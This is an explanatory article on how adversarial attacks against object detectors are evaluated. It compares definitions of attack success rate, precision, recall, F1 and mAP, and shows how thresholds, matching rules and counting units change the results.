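# Measuring adversarial attacks on object detectors: attack success rate, precision, recall, F1 and average confidence

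## What a detector outputs and how a detection is judged correct

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, marking where each one is and naming its class, such as person, car or stop sign. Object detectors are nearly always neural networks, and they run in vehicles, surveillance cameras, robots and medical imaging. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the detector go wrong. According to Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, the first attacks on modern detectors date from 2017 and altered pixels too slightly for people to notice. Later work turned to adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that someone can print and wear or stick on a sign.

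To score such an attack, researchers compare the detector's output with what is in the image. They need rules for which boxes count, how closely a box must fit an object, and which box is counted as correct when two land on the same object. Attack papers take most of these rules from ordinary detector benchmarks, and changing one rule can make a failed attack count as a success on the same image.

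### From raw candidates to a final list

For each image, a detector returns a list of predictions. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) represents each prediction as a triple (b, y, s), where b is the bounding box, an upright rectangle around the object; y is the class label; and s is the confidence score, a number from 0 to 1. The score ranks the predictions, but a wrong box can have a higher score than a right one.

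In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the network's raw output as a large pool of candidates, each with a box, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for every class. Two filters cut this pool down to the much shorter list a user sees.

The first filter is the confidence threshold, which discards every candidate whose score falls below a set value. No value is standard. Liang and colleagues use 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that take the class as a text prompt. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses 0.25, the default for the widely used YOLO family of detectors. A person detected with a score of 0.4 would therefore count at the 0.25 threshold but not at 0.5. Operators also lower the threshold to avoid misses and raise it to cut false alarms, as *Unleashing the Representational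 Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) points out. A detector's operating point is the threshold and other settings it runs with in practice.

The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates, since several candidate boxes usually cover the same object. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. NMS does not require knowledge of the true objects, so it runs in deployment as well as in tests. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that DETR, a transformer-based detector, predicts its set of boxes directly, without NMS.

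Some newer systems also lack the score. A vision-language model can answer a text prompt with the coordinates of a box, but Liang and colleagues note that such a box has no confidence value to threshold.

### Overlap, and a box that covers 45 percent of a person

Whether a box is in the right place is a matter of degree. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

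IoU = area of intersection / area of union

It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for boxes that coincide.

Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with an area of 20,000 pixels. Under attack, the detector boxes only the upper 45 percent of the person, an area of 100 × 90 = 9,000 pixels. The smaller box lies wholly inside the larger one, so their intersection is 9,000 pixels and their union is 20,000, which gives an IoU of 9,000 / 20,000 = 0.45. For the same image, box and score, the detector has missed the person if the evaluation requires an IoU of 0.5 but found the person if it requires 0.3.

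IoU is stricter than it may sound. If a predicted box matches the true box exactly, shifting it sideways by a third of its width lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, because the shift shrinks the area the boxes share and enlarges the area they cover together.

A threshold of 0.5 is the common convention, and Liang and colleagues call it the standard detection criterion. But Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, use 0.3 in their worked example and insist that authors always state the value. How strict the threshold should be depends on the use. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct a badly placed box by hand, with robotic grasping, where a slight misplacement can make the gripper fail. For a car approaching a pedestrian, a box around the head and chest may well be enough to trigger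 the brakes, though it would still count as a miss at 0.5.

### Matching boxes to objects

Evaluators start from the ground truth, the boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They then pair predictions with these objects one to one. A prediction can claim an object if it has the same class, if its IoU reaches the threshold, and if no other prediction has already taken that object. The pairing gives three counts:

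- **True positive (TP):** a predicted box matched to a real object.
- **False positive (FP):** a predicted box matched to none.
- **False negative (FN):** a real object with no matching box.

Five good boxes on one person thus yield one true positive and four false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, the box with an IoU of 0.45 counts as a false positive, and the person it failed to match counts as a false negative. TIDE, an error-analysis toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, calls this a localisation error, meaning that the box has the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.

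Sources differ on which box to match to an object when several are eligible. Padilla and colleagues choose the box with the highest IoU, while Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, match boxes in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Both cite the PASCAL VOC benchmark. Among attack papers, *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) also matches in order of confidence. The choice can change which boxes count as false positives. In one image of Padilla and colleagues' example, three boxes overlap a single object, with confidence scores of 67, 38 and 18 percent. The 18 percent box has the highest IoU, so it is matched to the object and the other two become false positives. If the confidence threshold is raised to 50 percent, the matched box is removed. The 67 percent box may or may not then be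 matched, depending on its own IoU and on whether the code applies the threshold before or after matching.

The fourth count, true negatives, is not usable for object detectors. A true negative would be a place where the detector correctly drew no box, and Padilla and colleagues point out that any image contains infinitely many boxes that should not be detected. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, cannot be calculated without this count, and substituting any large number would push accuracy close to 100 percent, with or without an attack. Some papers define true negatives for detectors anyway. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) lists them along with accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues base a false positive rate on them, defining a true negative as an undetected object that is not in the ground truth, which cannot be counted either. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation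 Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which tests attacks on radar images, avoids the problem by reporting false positives per image.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

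F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

All three depend on the confidence threshold. Padilla and colleagues' example has 15 real objects and 24 predicted boxes, matched once at an IoU threshold of 0.3. Applying four confidence thresholds to these boxes gives the following results, with F1 computed from their counts.

| Confidence threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
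|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| none | 7 | 17 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision because each newly admitted box may be right or wrong. F1 is almost the same in the last two rows, even though the number of false boxes more than doubles, because two more correct detections offset nine more false ones. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on what the detector is used for.

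### Average precision and its two averages

Average precision (AP) removes the choice of a single confidence threshold. The evaluator pools the predictions for one class from every image, sorts them by falling confidence, and recomputes precision and recall after each one. Plotted against each other, the pairs form a precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. The curve zigzags, so the usual method first replaces the precision at each recall level R with P*(R), the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. The area is then a sum of rectangles:

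AP = Σ (Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ) × P*(Rₙ₊₁)

For the 24 boxes above, this gives 24.56 percent. An older method, which averages the smoothed precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels, gives 26.84 percent for the same boxes. A two-point difference between papers can therefore come from the software.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over N classes:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₙ) / N

The name mAP commonly refers to one of two values. The first is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, often written mAP50 or mAP@0.5. The second, which became standard with the COCO benchmark, averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and is written mAP@0.5:0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.72 passes five of those ten thresholds, and the box with an IoU of 0.45 passes none.

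Scoring at a single IoU threshold of 0.5 and averaging over ten thresholds can rank detectors differently. In the COCO results that Padilla and colleagues reproduce, YOLO v3 scores higher than one version of Faster R-CNN at an IoU of 0.5 (57.9 to 55.7) but lower on the ten-threshold average (33.0 to 34.9). The terminology is also confusing, because Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over IoU thresholds and use "AP" for a figure that already averages over classes.

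AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If an attack halved every score, AP would not change as long as the evaluation still included all the boxes, but many of those boxes would fall below a fixed confidence threshold. *Fluently Lying*, for example, counts detections from a confidence of 0.25 upwards but computes mAP from 0.001 upwards. A person whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 is therefore no longer counted but can still contribute to mAP.

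AP also requires confidence scores to rank detections. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) therefore counts errors by TIDE category instead of using conventional mAP.

### Four ways an attack can make a detector fail

In a vanishing attack, the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian on a crossing, which adds one false negative. In a fabrication attack, it reports a car on an empty road, which adds one false positive.

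Mislabelling leaves the box in place and changes the class. Chow and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that the detector labels as an umbrella. This counts as a false negative for stop signs and a false positive for umbrellas. A detector can also return both the correct and the wrong label for the same object, as *BadDet+* (2026) notes in a study of backdoor attacks, which plant the fault during training. In that case, a car can still obey the stop sign because the detector still reports it.

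In mislocalisation, the detector predicts the right class but gives the box the wrong shape or position. For example, the box around the pedestrian shrinks to the upper 45 percent or shifts to one side. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) treats this as a separate attack, and *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) measures it by how far IoU falls. Chow and colleagues' targeted attacks cover only the other three failures, while Nguyen and colleagues classify shrunken boxes as vanishing. The classification matters because mislocalisation is the only failure that can leave all three counts unchanged. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, the shrunken box is still a true positive.

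A single mAP figure does not show which kind of failure occurred. *BadDet+* calls it a poor proxy for disappearance, since duplicates, misplaced boxes and confused classes also lower it. Liang and colleagues show that similar headline claims can cover very different failures. They put adversarial patches on pictures of people and counted only pictures in which the model still found the person with a plain grey square in place of the patch. YOLO11s, a small conventional detector, returned no person box in 72.8 percent of those pictures and a stray box in another 5.5 percent. Qwen3-VL-2B, a compact vision-language model, always returned a box, but the box fitted neither the person nor the patch in 18.7 percent of pictures and sat on the patch in 1.5 percent. Misplaced boxes are harder for downstream software to notice than missing ones, because they look like any other box.

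Image classification is simpler because a classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, so an attack either changes the label or it does not. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, defines its fooling rate as the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterwards. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, lists one main measure of this kind for classifiers, but for detectors it lists both the drop in mAP and the loss of correctly detected objects. Suppose a picture shows five people, and after the attack three boxes are intact, one is gone and one has shrunk to an IoU of 0.45. The attack success rate is the share of attacked objects or images on which the attack had its stated effect, so for this picture it could be one fifth, two fifths or 100%.

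## How attack success rate is defined

Defining an attack success rate (ASR) requires a test for whether the attack worked on a given object or image, and a choice of which objects or images to count in the denominator. Chow and colleagues gave formulas that specify both for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, but each produces strange results in some simple cases.

### The three formulas

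All three compare the detector's output on a clean image with its output on the attacked version of the same image. The symbols are:

- D is the set of test images and |D| is their number. x is a clean image, and x′ is the same image after the attack.
- Ô(x) is the set of objects the detector reports in x, after the confidence threshold and NMS. |Ô(x)| is how many there are. The hat marks them as predictions, not human labels.
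- ô is one object in Ô(x), and ô′ is one object in Ô(x′).
- Σₓ adds over all images in D, and Σₒ adds over all objects ô in Ô(x).
- 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.
- t is the lowest IoU at which two boxes count as the same object. Chow and colleagues call it predefined but give no value.
- T gives, for each class, the wrong class the attacker wants in its place, such as umbrella for stop sign.

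For vanishing attacks, ASR is the share of objects detected in the clean images that no box covers in the attacked images:

ASR = Σₓ Σₒ 1[no ô′ in Ô(x′) has IoU(ô, ô′) ≥ t] / Σₓ |Ô(x)|

For fabrication attacks, it is the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before:

ASR = (1 / |D|) × Σₓ 1[|Ô(x′)| > |Ô(x)|]

For mislabelling attacks, it is the share of objects detected in the clean images that have a box with the attacker's chosen label in the attacked images:

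ASR = Σₓ Σₒ 1[some ô′ in Ô(x′) has IoU(ô, ô′) ≥ t and the class T(class of ô)] / Σₓ |Ô(x)|

Suppose a detector finds two people, a car and a stop sign in a clean street photo. In the attacked photo it reports five objects: one of the two people, the car labelled "bus", the stop sign once as a stop sign and once as an umbrella, and a dog on an empty stretch of road. One of the four original objects no longer has a box, so the vanishing ASR is 25 percent. The detector reports more objects than it did in the clean photo, so the fabrication ASR for this photo is 100 percent. If the attacker wanted cars to become buses and stop signs to become umbrellas, the attack succeeded on two of the four original objects, so the mislabelling ASR is 50 percent.

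Now suppose the detector also drops the correct label on the stop sign and reports it only as an umbrella. Its output is now worse, but the total falls to four boxes, so the fabrication ASR drops from 100 percent to 0 even though the detector still reports a nonexistent dog on the road.

### Vanishing: a count without classes or matching

The vanishing formula needs no human labels, because its reference is the detector's own output on the clean image. It also gives exactly 0 when the attack changes nothing. However, the detector's mistakes on the clean image affect the score. If the detector detects a coat on a hook as a person and the attack removes that false box, the removal counts as a success even though it corrects an error. The formula also leaves out any real person the detector missed in the clean image.

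The formula also has no class check. If an attack made the detector label every person as a bird but left all the boxes in place, the vanishing ASR would be 0. Chow and colleagues have a separate formula for mislabelling, and without that second figure a reader might conclude that the detector still finds people.

The formula also does not pair boxes one to one, as detector benchmarks do, so a single box can match two of the original objects. For example, two people stand close together, each in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with the second box 50 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes have an IoU of 50/150 = 0.33, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps both. Under attack, the detector returns only one box of the same size, halfway between them, which has an IoU of 75/125 = 0.6 with each original box. At t = 0.5, the formula counts both people as still detected and gives an ASR of 0,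 whereas one-to-one matching would count one of them as missed.

The error can also go in the opposite direction when a detector still places boxes on a person but they fit too badly to count. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes patches that break one detection into several overlapping boxes, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5.

*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) adopts this formula for patches on people but prints the inequality the wrong way round, with "≤ t" in place of "≥ t". As printed, the formula counts an object as vanished if no box in the attacked image has a *low* overlap with it. An attack with no effect on a photo of one person would then score 100 percent, because it leaves one well-fitting box and no poorly fitting ones. The reversed sign is very likely a misprint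 and need not affect the paper's results, but anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get wrong success rates.

### Fabrication: a comparison of two totals

The fabrication formula uses only the number of boxes, and one invented box has the same effect as five hundred. If an attack removes three real objects and invents three false ones, the totals match and the attack does not count as a success. An attack that removes three and invents two does not count either, even though the detector has made five errors.

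The extra box can also be correct. If the attack makes the detector detect a cyclist it had missed, the total rises by one and the image counts as a success. The same happens if the detector puts two boxes on a person who had one.

The formula is also sensitive to tiny changes in score, because one box decides the result for a whole image. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a candidate whose score moves from 0.49 to 0.51 adds a box, and slight random noise could cause that in some images without an attack. Borderline scores affect the vanishing formula too, but each one changes the result for only one object in the test set. Running the fabrication count on images with harmless noise of the same strength would show how much of the ASR comes from the attack.

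Comparing the attacked output with human labels prevents removed and invented boxes from cancelling each other out. For object-generation attacks, Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if it contains at least one box that meets their conditions for an invented object. An image with one invented box therefore still counts the same as an image with five hundred.

A measure of quantity would separate those two cases. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) has a measure called hallucinations per image, but it also defines this as the percentage of predicted boxes that overlap no labelled object. If a detector predicts four correct boxes in an image, adding one false box gives a count of 1 and a percentage of 20, while adding 500 gives a count of 500 and a percentage of 99.2. The count keeps rising as false boxes are added, but the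 percentage levels off just below 100.

### Mislabelling: the wrong label may join the right one

The mislabelling formula requires a box with the attacker's label but does not require the correct label to disappear. The backdoor study *BadDet+* also reports the true detection rate, which is the share of attacked objects that the detector still reports under their original class. In its tests on COCO images with a detector called FCOS, an older attack, BadDet, had an ASR of 99.45 percent and a true detection rate of 75.94 percent. Since the two add up to 175.39, at least 75.39 percent of the objects must have had both labels. The new attack proposed in *BadDet+* had a slightly lower ASR, 99.28 percent, but left the correct label on far fewer objects, with a true detection rate of 2.78 percent.

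An object of the target class already in the scene can also create a false success. If the attacker wants the detector to label a person as a bicycle and the person is sitting on one, the bicycle's box may overlap the person enough to satisfy the formula before any attack. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) avoids this by choosing a target class that does not appear in the original image. It also scores only the object under attack.

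Leaving them out solves another problem. Chow and colleagues give an example in which an attacker changes only stop signs and leaves people and cars alone, but their denominator contains every detected object. In a photo with one stop sign and four people, a perfect attack would have an ASR of 20 percent. If T instead maps each untouched class to itself, all four people count as successful attacks because they keep their correct label, and the ASR is 80 percent with no attack at all. This does not affect their experiments, where the attack can change objects of any class, but it would affect anyone who used the formula for an attack on a single class.

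An attack may also produce a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted. To include these cases, Chow and colleagues add a misdetection rate, which still requires the box to be in the right place but accepts any incorrect class. When they chose the least likely class as the target, ASR was below 80 percent while the misdetection rate was close to 100 percent. The misdetection rate is probably more useful to someone who depends on the detector, because any wrong label for a stop sign is equally useless to them.

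### Untargeted attacks have no formula

Chow and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as successful if the detector gives an incorrect result of any form, but they define no ASR for it and instead compare mAP on clean and attacked images. That choice makes sense because an ASR based on their description would be the share of images with at least one error, and most detectors make an error in crowded scenes even without an attack.

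mAP suits an attack that may cause any kind of error, but it cannot replace a count of missing objects. *BadDet+* reports both figures for UBA, an earlier backdoor attack meant to make objects disappear. On FCOS, mAP under attack was only 4.89, which looks like a nearly blind detector, yet the ASR was 28.65 percent, so the detector still found about 71 percent of the attacked objects under the right class. On a third detector, DINO, a low mAP of 0.19 did go with an ASR of 97.88 percent. Besides the duplicate and misplaced boxes that also lower mAP, the test design may explain some of the gap, since the ASR test attacks one object at a time, while earlier mAP tests put the trigger on every object.

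When Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of published attacks, they left out the fooling rate, the share of images on which an attack succeeds, because each paper defines success to suit its own aim. They instead reported the percentage drop in mAP from its value on clean images.

### Six choices behind every ASR

Any attack success rate (ASR) depends on six choices, and Chow and colleagues' vanishing formula shows one way to make them.

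| Choice | Main options | In the vanishing formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reference boxes | Human labels, or the detector's boxes on the clean image | Boxes on the clean image |
| Denominator | All objects, or only those the detector found before the attack | Objects found before the attack |
| IoU threshold | Often 0.5, sometimes lower or higher | Left open |
| Confidence threshold | Set by the author or the detector's default | Left open |
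| Class check | Any box counts, or only a box with a particular class | None |
| Unit | Object, image or video frame | Object |

The choice between labels and clean predictions as the reference can change the result even when the detector finds the object in the clean image. Suppose a detector's clean box has the right size but sits to the right of the labelled box by 25 percent of its width, which gives an IoU of 0.6. An attack increases the offset to 40 percent. The box's IoU with the label is now 0.43, so the object counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5. But the attacked box is 15 percent of a width away from the clean box, with an IoU of 0.74, so the attack counts as a failure when clean predictions are the reference. Labels are the better reference for measuring whether the detector still locates the object, and clean predictions are better for measuring how much the attack changed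 the detector's output.

The class check can reverse a result in the same way. For disappearance attacks, *BadDet+* counts an object as gone when the detector no longer reports its original class. A stop sign detected only as an "umbrella" is therefore a successful disappearance in *BadDet+* but a failed one under the vanishing formula of Chow and colleagues. The paper on out-of-distribution smoothing reports separate rates for missing objects and wrong classes. These rates cannot be added together, because the first is a percentage of labelled objects and the second is a percentage of predicted boxes.

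### What to divide by

Suppose a test set has 100 labelled objects, and the detector finds 90 of them in the clean images. Under attack, it finds 30 of those 90 and none of the other ten. One definition of attack success rate (ASR) is the share of previously detected objects that the attack hides, which is 60/90 = 66.7 percent. Another is the share of all labelled objects that have no matching box under attack, which is 70/100 = 70 percent.

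The second figure is 1 minus recall, or the false negative rate, and it is already 10 percent with no attack. The disappearance rate in the paper on out-of-distribution smoothing is of this kind, because it divides by all labelled boxes. The first rule gives 0 percent with no attack, and classifier studies such as *SAIPAS* apply it to whole images.

A gap of 3.3 points may seem harmless, but it depends on the detector. If r is clean recall and a is the ASR among objects found before the attack, the other rule gives:

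ASR over all objects = (1 − r) + r × a

The difference between the two rates is (1 − r) × (1 − a). It is small when either the detector or the attack is strong, and large when both are weak. If clean recall is 0.5 (r = 0.5) and the attack hides a tenth of the objects the detector had found (a = 0.1), the two rates are 10 percent and 55 percent.

Some attack studies do test detectors that weak. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B correctly located the person in only 27.6 percent of street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset when there was no patch. An attack success rate computed over all those scenes would be 72.4 percent before any patch was added.

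Dividing only by objects found before the attack also has a drawback, because each detector then has its own test set. Liang and colleagues count only pictures where the model still finds the person behind a grey square, so they could use only 305 of their 999 Waymo images for InternVL3-2B, presumably the easier ones. If a detector finds only large people in good light, its ASR covers only those people, while a better detector's ASR also covers difficult cases. Scoring both detectors on the objects that both found would make the comparison fairer but would shrink the test set further.

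Measuring the rate also requires tracking individual objects, because an attack can reveal some while hiding others. Suppose the attack in the first example also leads the detector to find four of the ten objects it had missed. Of the original 90, 60 are still undetected, so the first rate stays at 66.7 percent. The totals alone, 90 detections before the attack and 34 after, would give a loss of 56 out of 90, or 62.2 percent.

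### Thresholds can decide the result

Suppose a detector gives every person in a test set a score of 0.9, and a patch lowers those scores to 0.4 without moving the boxes. The ASR is 100 percent at a confidence threshold of 0.5, because the detector reports nobody, but 0 percent at a threshold of 0.25, because it still reports everybody. Both thresholds are in common use. The Faster R-CNN detector that Chow and colleagues tested has a default threshold of 0.70, so lowering a person's score from 0.9 to 0.6 would be enough to remove that detection.

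*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) includes a real example of this. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector finds none of the objects in the attacked image, but at 0.25 it still finds objects, though inaccurately. The paper defines complete success as the misdetection of every object, so the attack clearly succeeds at 0.50, but its success at 0.25 is doubtful.

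Liang and colleagues tested the effect across whole image sets, keeping each patch fixed and changing only the confidence threshold. The results below are for YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO, which all take the class to detect as a text prompt.

| Detector | ASR at 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.3 | ASR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 23.1% |
| Grounding DINO, small | 4.5% | 29.3% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
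| Grounding DINO, larger | 3.6% | 22.5% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Both versions of Grounding DINO look safer than YOLO-World at a threshold of 0.1 but worse at every higher threshold. Their scores under attack probably fall mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, so the patch weakens the detections without erasing them. By contrast, the ASR for YOLO11s is already 67.2 percent at a threshold of 0.1 and rises only to 83.8 percent at 0.7. The patch seems to push most of that detector's scores close to zero, so lowering the threshold would recover few of the missed people.

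The extra false boxes that a low threshold admits can also distort the ASR. If the rule accepts any overlapping box, more false boxes make it more likely that one happens to overlap a person the detector missed.

Raising the confidence threshold makes vanishing attacks look stronger and fabrication attacks look weaker, even though the attacks haven't changed. For example, if a fabrication attack makes the detector output false boxes with scores of 0.4, its ASR can be 100 percent at a threshold of 0.25 but is 0 at 0.5. Plotting ASR against the threshold avoids this problem, provided the plot also shows how many false boxes the detector produces on clean images at each threshold.

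The IoU threshold also affects vanishing and mislabelling attacks in opposite ways. A stricter threshold turns poorly fitting boxes into misses, which can only raise the number of vanished objects in a fixed set. A mislabelling attack succeeds only if the box stays in place, so a stricter threshold can only lower its number of successes. The threshold of 0.3 in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* therefore favours the attacker, though it would favour the detector in a vanishing test.

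The ASR for a vanishing attack depends more on the IoU threshold when the detector still returns boxes. When Liang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the ASR rose from 55.2 to 68.6 percent for PaliGemma 2-3B, which mostly returned no box under attack, and from 20.1 to 95.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-2B, which always returned one. A threshold of 0.9 is strict, since a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by little more than 5 percent of its width. Most of the extra failures for Qwen3-VL-2B are boxes that a person would call on target or nearly so.

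### Objects, images and frames

Suppose every test image shows four people, and an attack hides each of them independently with a probability of 0.3. The ASR is 30 percent if each person is counted separately. If an image counts as a success when at least one person is missing, the ASR is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If all four must be missing, it is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. The three figures move further apart as the number of people per image increases.

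| People per image | ASR by person | ASR by image, at least one missing | ASR by image, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | less than 0.001% |

Independence is one extreme case. In the opposite case, a change to the whole image may hide either everyone or no one, and then all three rates are 30 percent regardless of the number of people. Real attacks should mostly lie between these cases, so there is no reliable way to convert a published rate from one unit to another.

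Liu and colleagues use the strict rule for disappearance, under which an image is a success only if the detector finds none of the labelled objects, either of one target class or of all classes. Nguyen and colleagues also describe two "blind degree" measures which, despite their name, are lower when the detector misses more. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. For the four independent people, these would be 99.2 percent and 2.8.

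Even a per-object rate depends on how it is averaged. Suppose an attack hides everyone in ten photos of one person each, but no one in a photo of a crowd of 40. Pooling all the people, as Chow and colleagues' formula does, gives 10/50 = 20 percent. Averaging the rates for each photo gives 10/11 = 91 percent. Pooling gives more weight to the crowd, where people tend to be small. The frequency-attention paper accounts for object size by reporting separate rates for small, medium and large objects. *BadDet+* makes a new copy of the image for each object and attacks only that object, so a trigger on one object cannot affect the result for its neighbour.

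For video, the unit is usually the frame. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoor attacks in real scenes, defines attack success rate as the share of frames containing the trigger in which the detector misses the person. It uses a separate rate for frames in which the detector gives the person the wrong class. When an attack has two targets, a person and an umbrella, a frame counts as a success only if the attack achieves its goal for each. If it succeeded on the person in 80 percent of frames and on the umbrella in 80 percent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, depending on how often the failures coincide.

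A rate by frame also leaves out the order of the frames. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 300 frames, and an ASR of 50 percent means the detector missed the person in 150 of them. If it missed the person in every second frame, each gap would last a thirtieth of a second, and software that tracks people from frame to frame could easily fill it in. If it missed the person in the first 150 frames, the person would go undetected for five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres.

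## What precision, recall and F1 show under attack

An attack success rate counts only the effect the attacker wanted. Precision, recall and F1 cover everything the detector reports, so they also reflect side effects, such as false boxes that appear while real objects go undetected. Researchers compute them on both the clean and the attacked images, and take the change as the effect of the attack.

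### Three attacks on the same detector

Suppose a test set has 100 labelled objects. On the clean images, a detector returns 100 boxes, of which 90 match an object and 10 match nothing. The table shows the results of three attacks on this detector. The vanishing attack leaves 30 correct boxes and 2 false ones. The fabrication attack keeps all 90 correct boxes and adds 200 false ones. The mislabelling attack gives 60 of the 90 correct boxes a wrong class without moving them.

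| Images | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vanishing | 30 | 2 | 70 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Fabrication | 90 | 210 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Mislabelling, class must match | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mislabelling, any class accepted | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the vanishing attack, precision rises from 0.90 to 0.94, even though the detector misses 70 objects instead of 10. Precision depends only on the boxes that remain, and the attack removed a larger share of the false boxes (8 of 10) than of the correct ones (60 of 90). Similarly, recall ignores false boxes, so it stays at 0.90 under the fabrication attack even though 70% of the boxes are false.

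F1 falls to almost the same value under both attacks, so F1 alone is not enough to identify the type of failure. Computed from the counts, it is 60/132 for the vanishing attack and 180/400 for the fabrication attack, or about 0.45 in each case. Under the vanishing attack, a car relying on the detector would fail to brake for most pedestrians, while under the fabrication attack it would brake for pedestrians who do not exist.

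Even without an attack, detectors can have similar F1 scores but very different precision and recall. *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, a study of sonar images from underwater vehicles, reports precision and recall at a confidence threshold of 0.30 and an IoU threshold of 0.50. In one test, SSD found every target of a type called Manta with a precision of 0.205, while Faster R-CNN found only a third of them with a precision of 0.455. These figures give F1 scores of 0.34 for SSD and 0.38 for Faster R-CNN. DETR also found every Manta target, but its precision was 0.012, or roughly 80 false boxes for each correct one.

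F1 can also be undefined when an attack succeeds completely. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) points out that this happens when there are no true positives, even if the detector returns boxes. Precision and recall are then both 0, so their harmonic mean divides 0 by 0. Calculating F1 from counts, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives 0 as long as there is at least one object or box. Software that skips undefined values when averaging F1 over classes would leave out the classes where the attack eliminated every true positive.

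### A wrong box counts as two errors

The mislabelling attack affects 60 objects but adds 60 false positives and 60 false negatives, because each wrong label counts as one of each. Suppose instead that an attack made the detector miss the same 60 objects and left the 10 original false boxes unchanged. Recall would still be 0.30, but precision would be 30/40 = 0.75 and F1 would be 0.43. Mislabelling has a lower F1, 0.30, even though it leaves a box on each of the 60 objects.

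A misplaced box also produces a false positive and a false negative once its IoU falls below the threshold, and splitting a detection into several such boxes adds more false positives. If an attack replaced the correct box on each of the 60 objects with three boxes below the threshold, the count would be 30 true positives, 190 false positives and 70 false negatives. F1 would drop to 0.19, less than half its value when the detector returns no boxes for those objects.

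Whether it is fair to count a second error depends on what the detector is for. If it labels a pedestrian as a traffic light, a car could fail to yield to the pedestrian and also stop for a light that isn't there, so counting two errors seems about right. If the box around the pedestrian only shrinks, counting one missed person and one falsely detected person describes the scene poorly.

Accepting any class stops a mislabelled object from counting as two errors, but it also hides the attack, as the last row of the table shows. A confusion matrix records each kind of failure separately. Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used detection toolkit, describes one that matches boxes to objects regardless of class. Each relabelled stop sign is then one entry in the cell for "true class stop sign, predicted class umbrella". Missed objects go into a background row,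 and boxes drawn where there is no object go into a background column. A misplaced box below the IoU threshold still adds an entry to both, so the matrix prevents double counting only for wrong labels.

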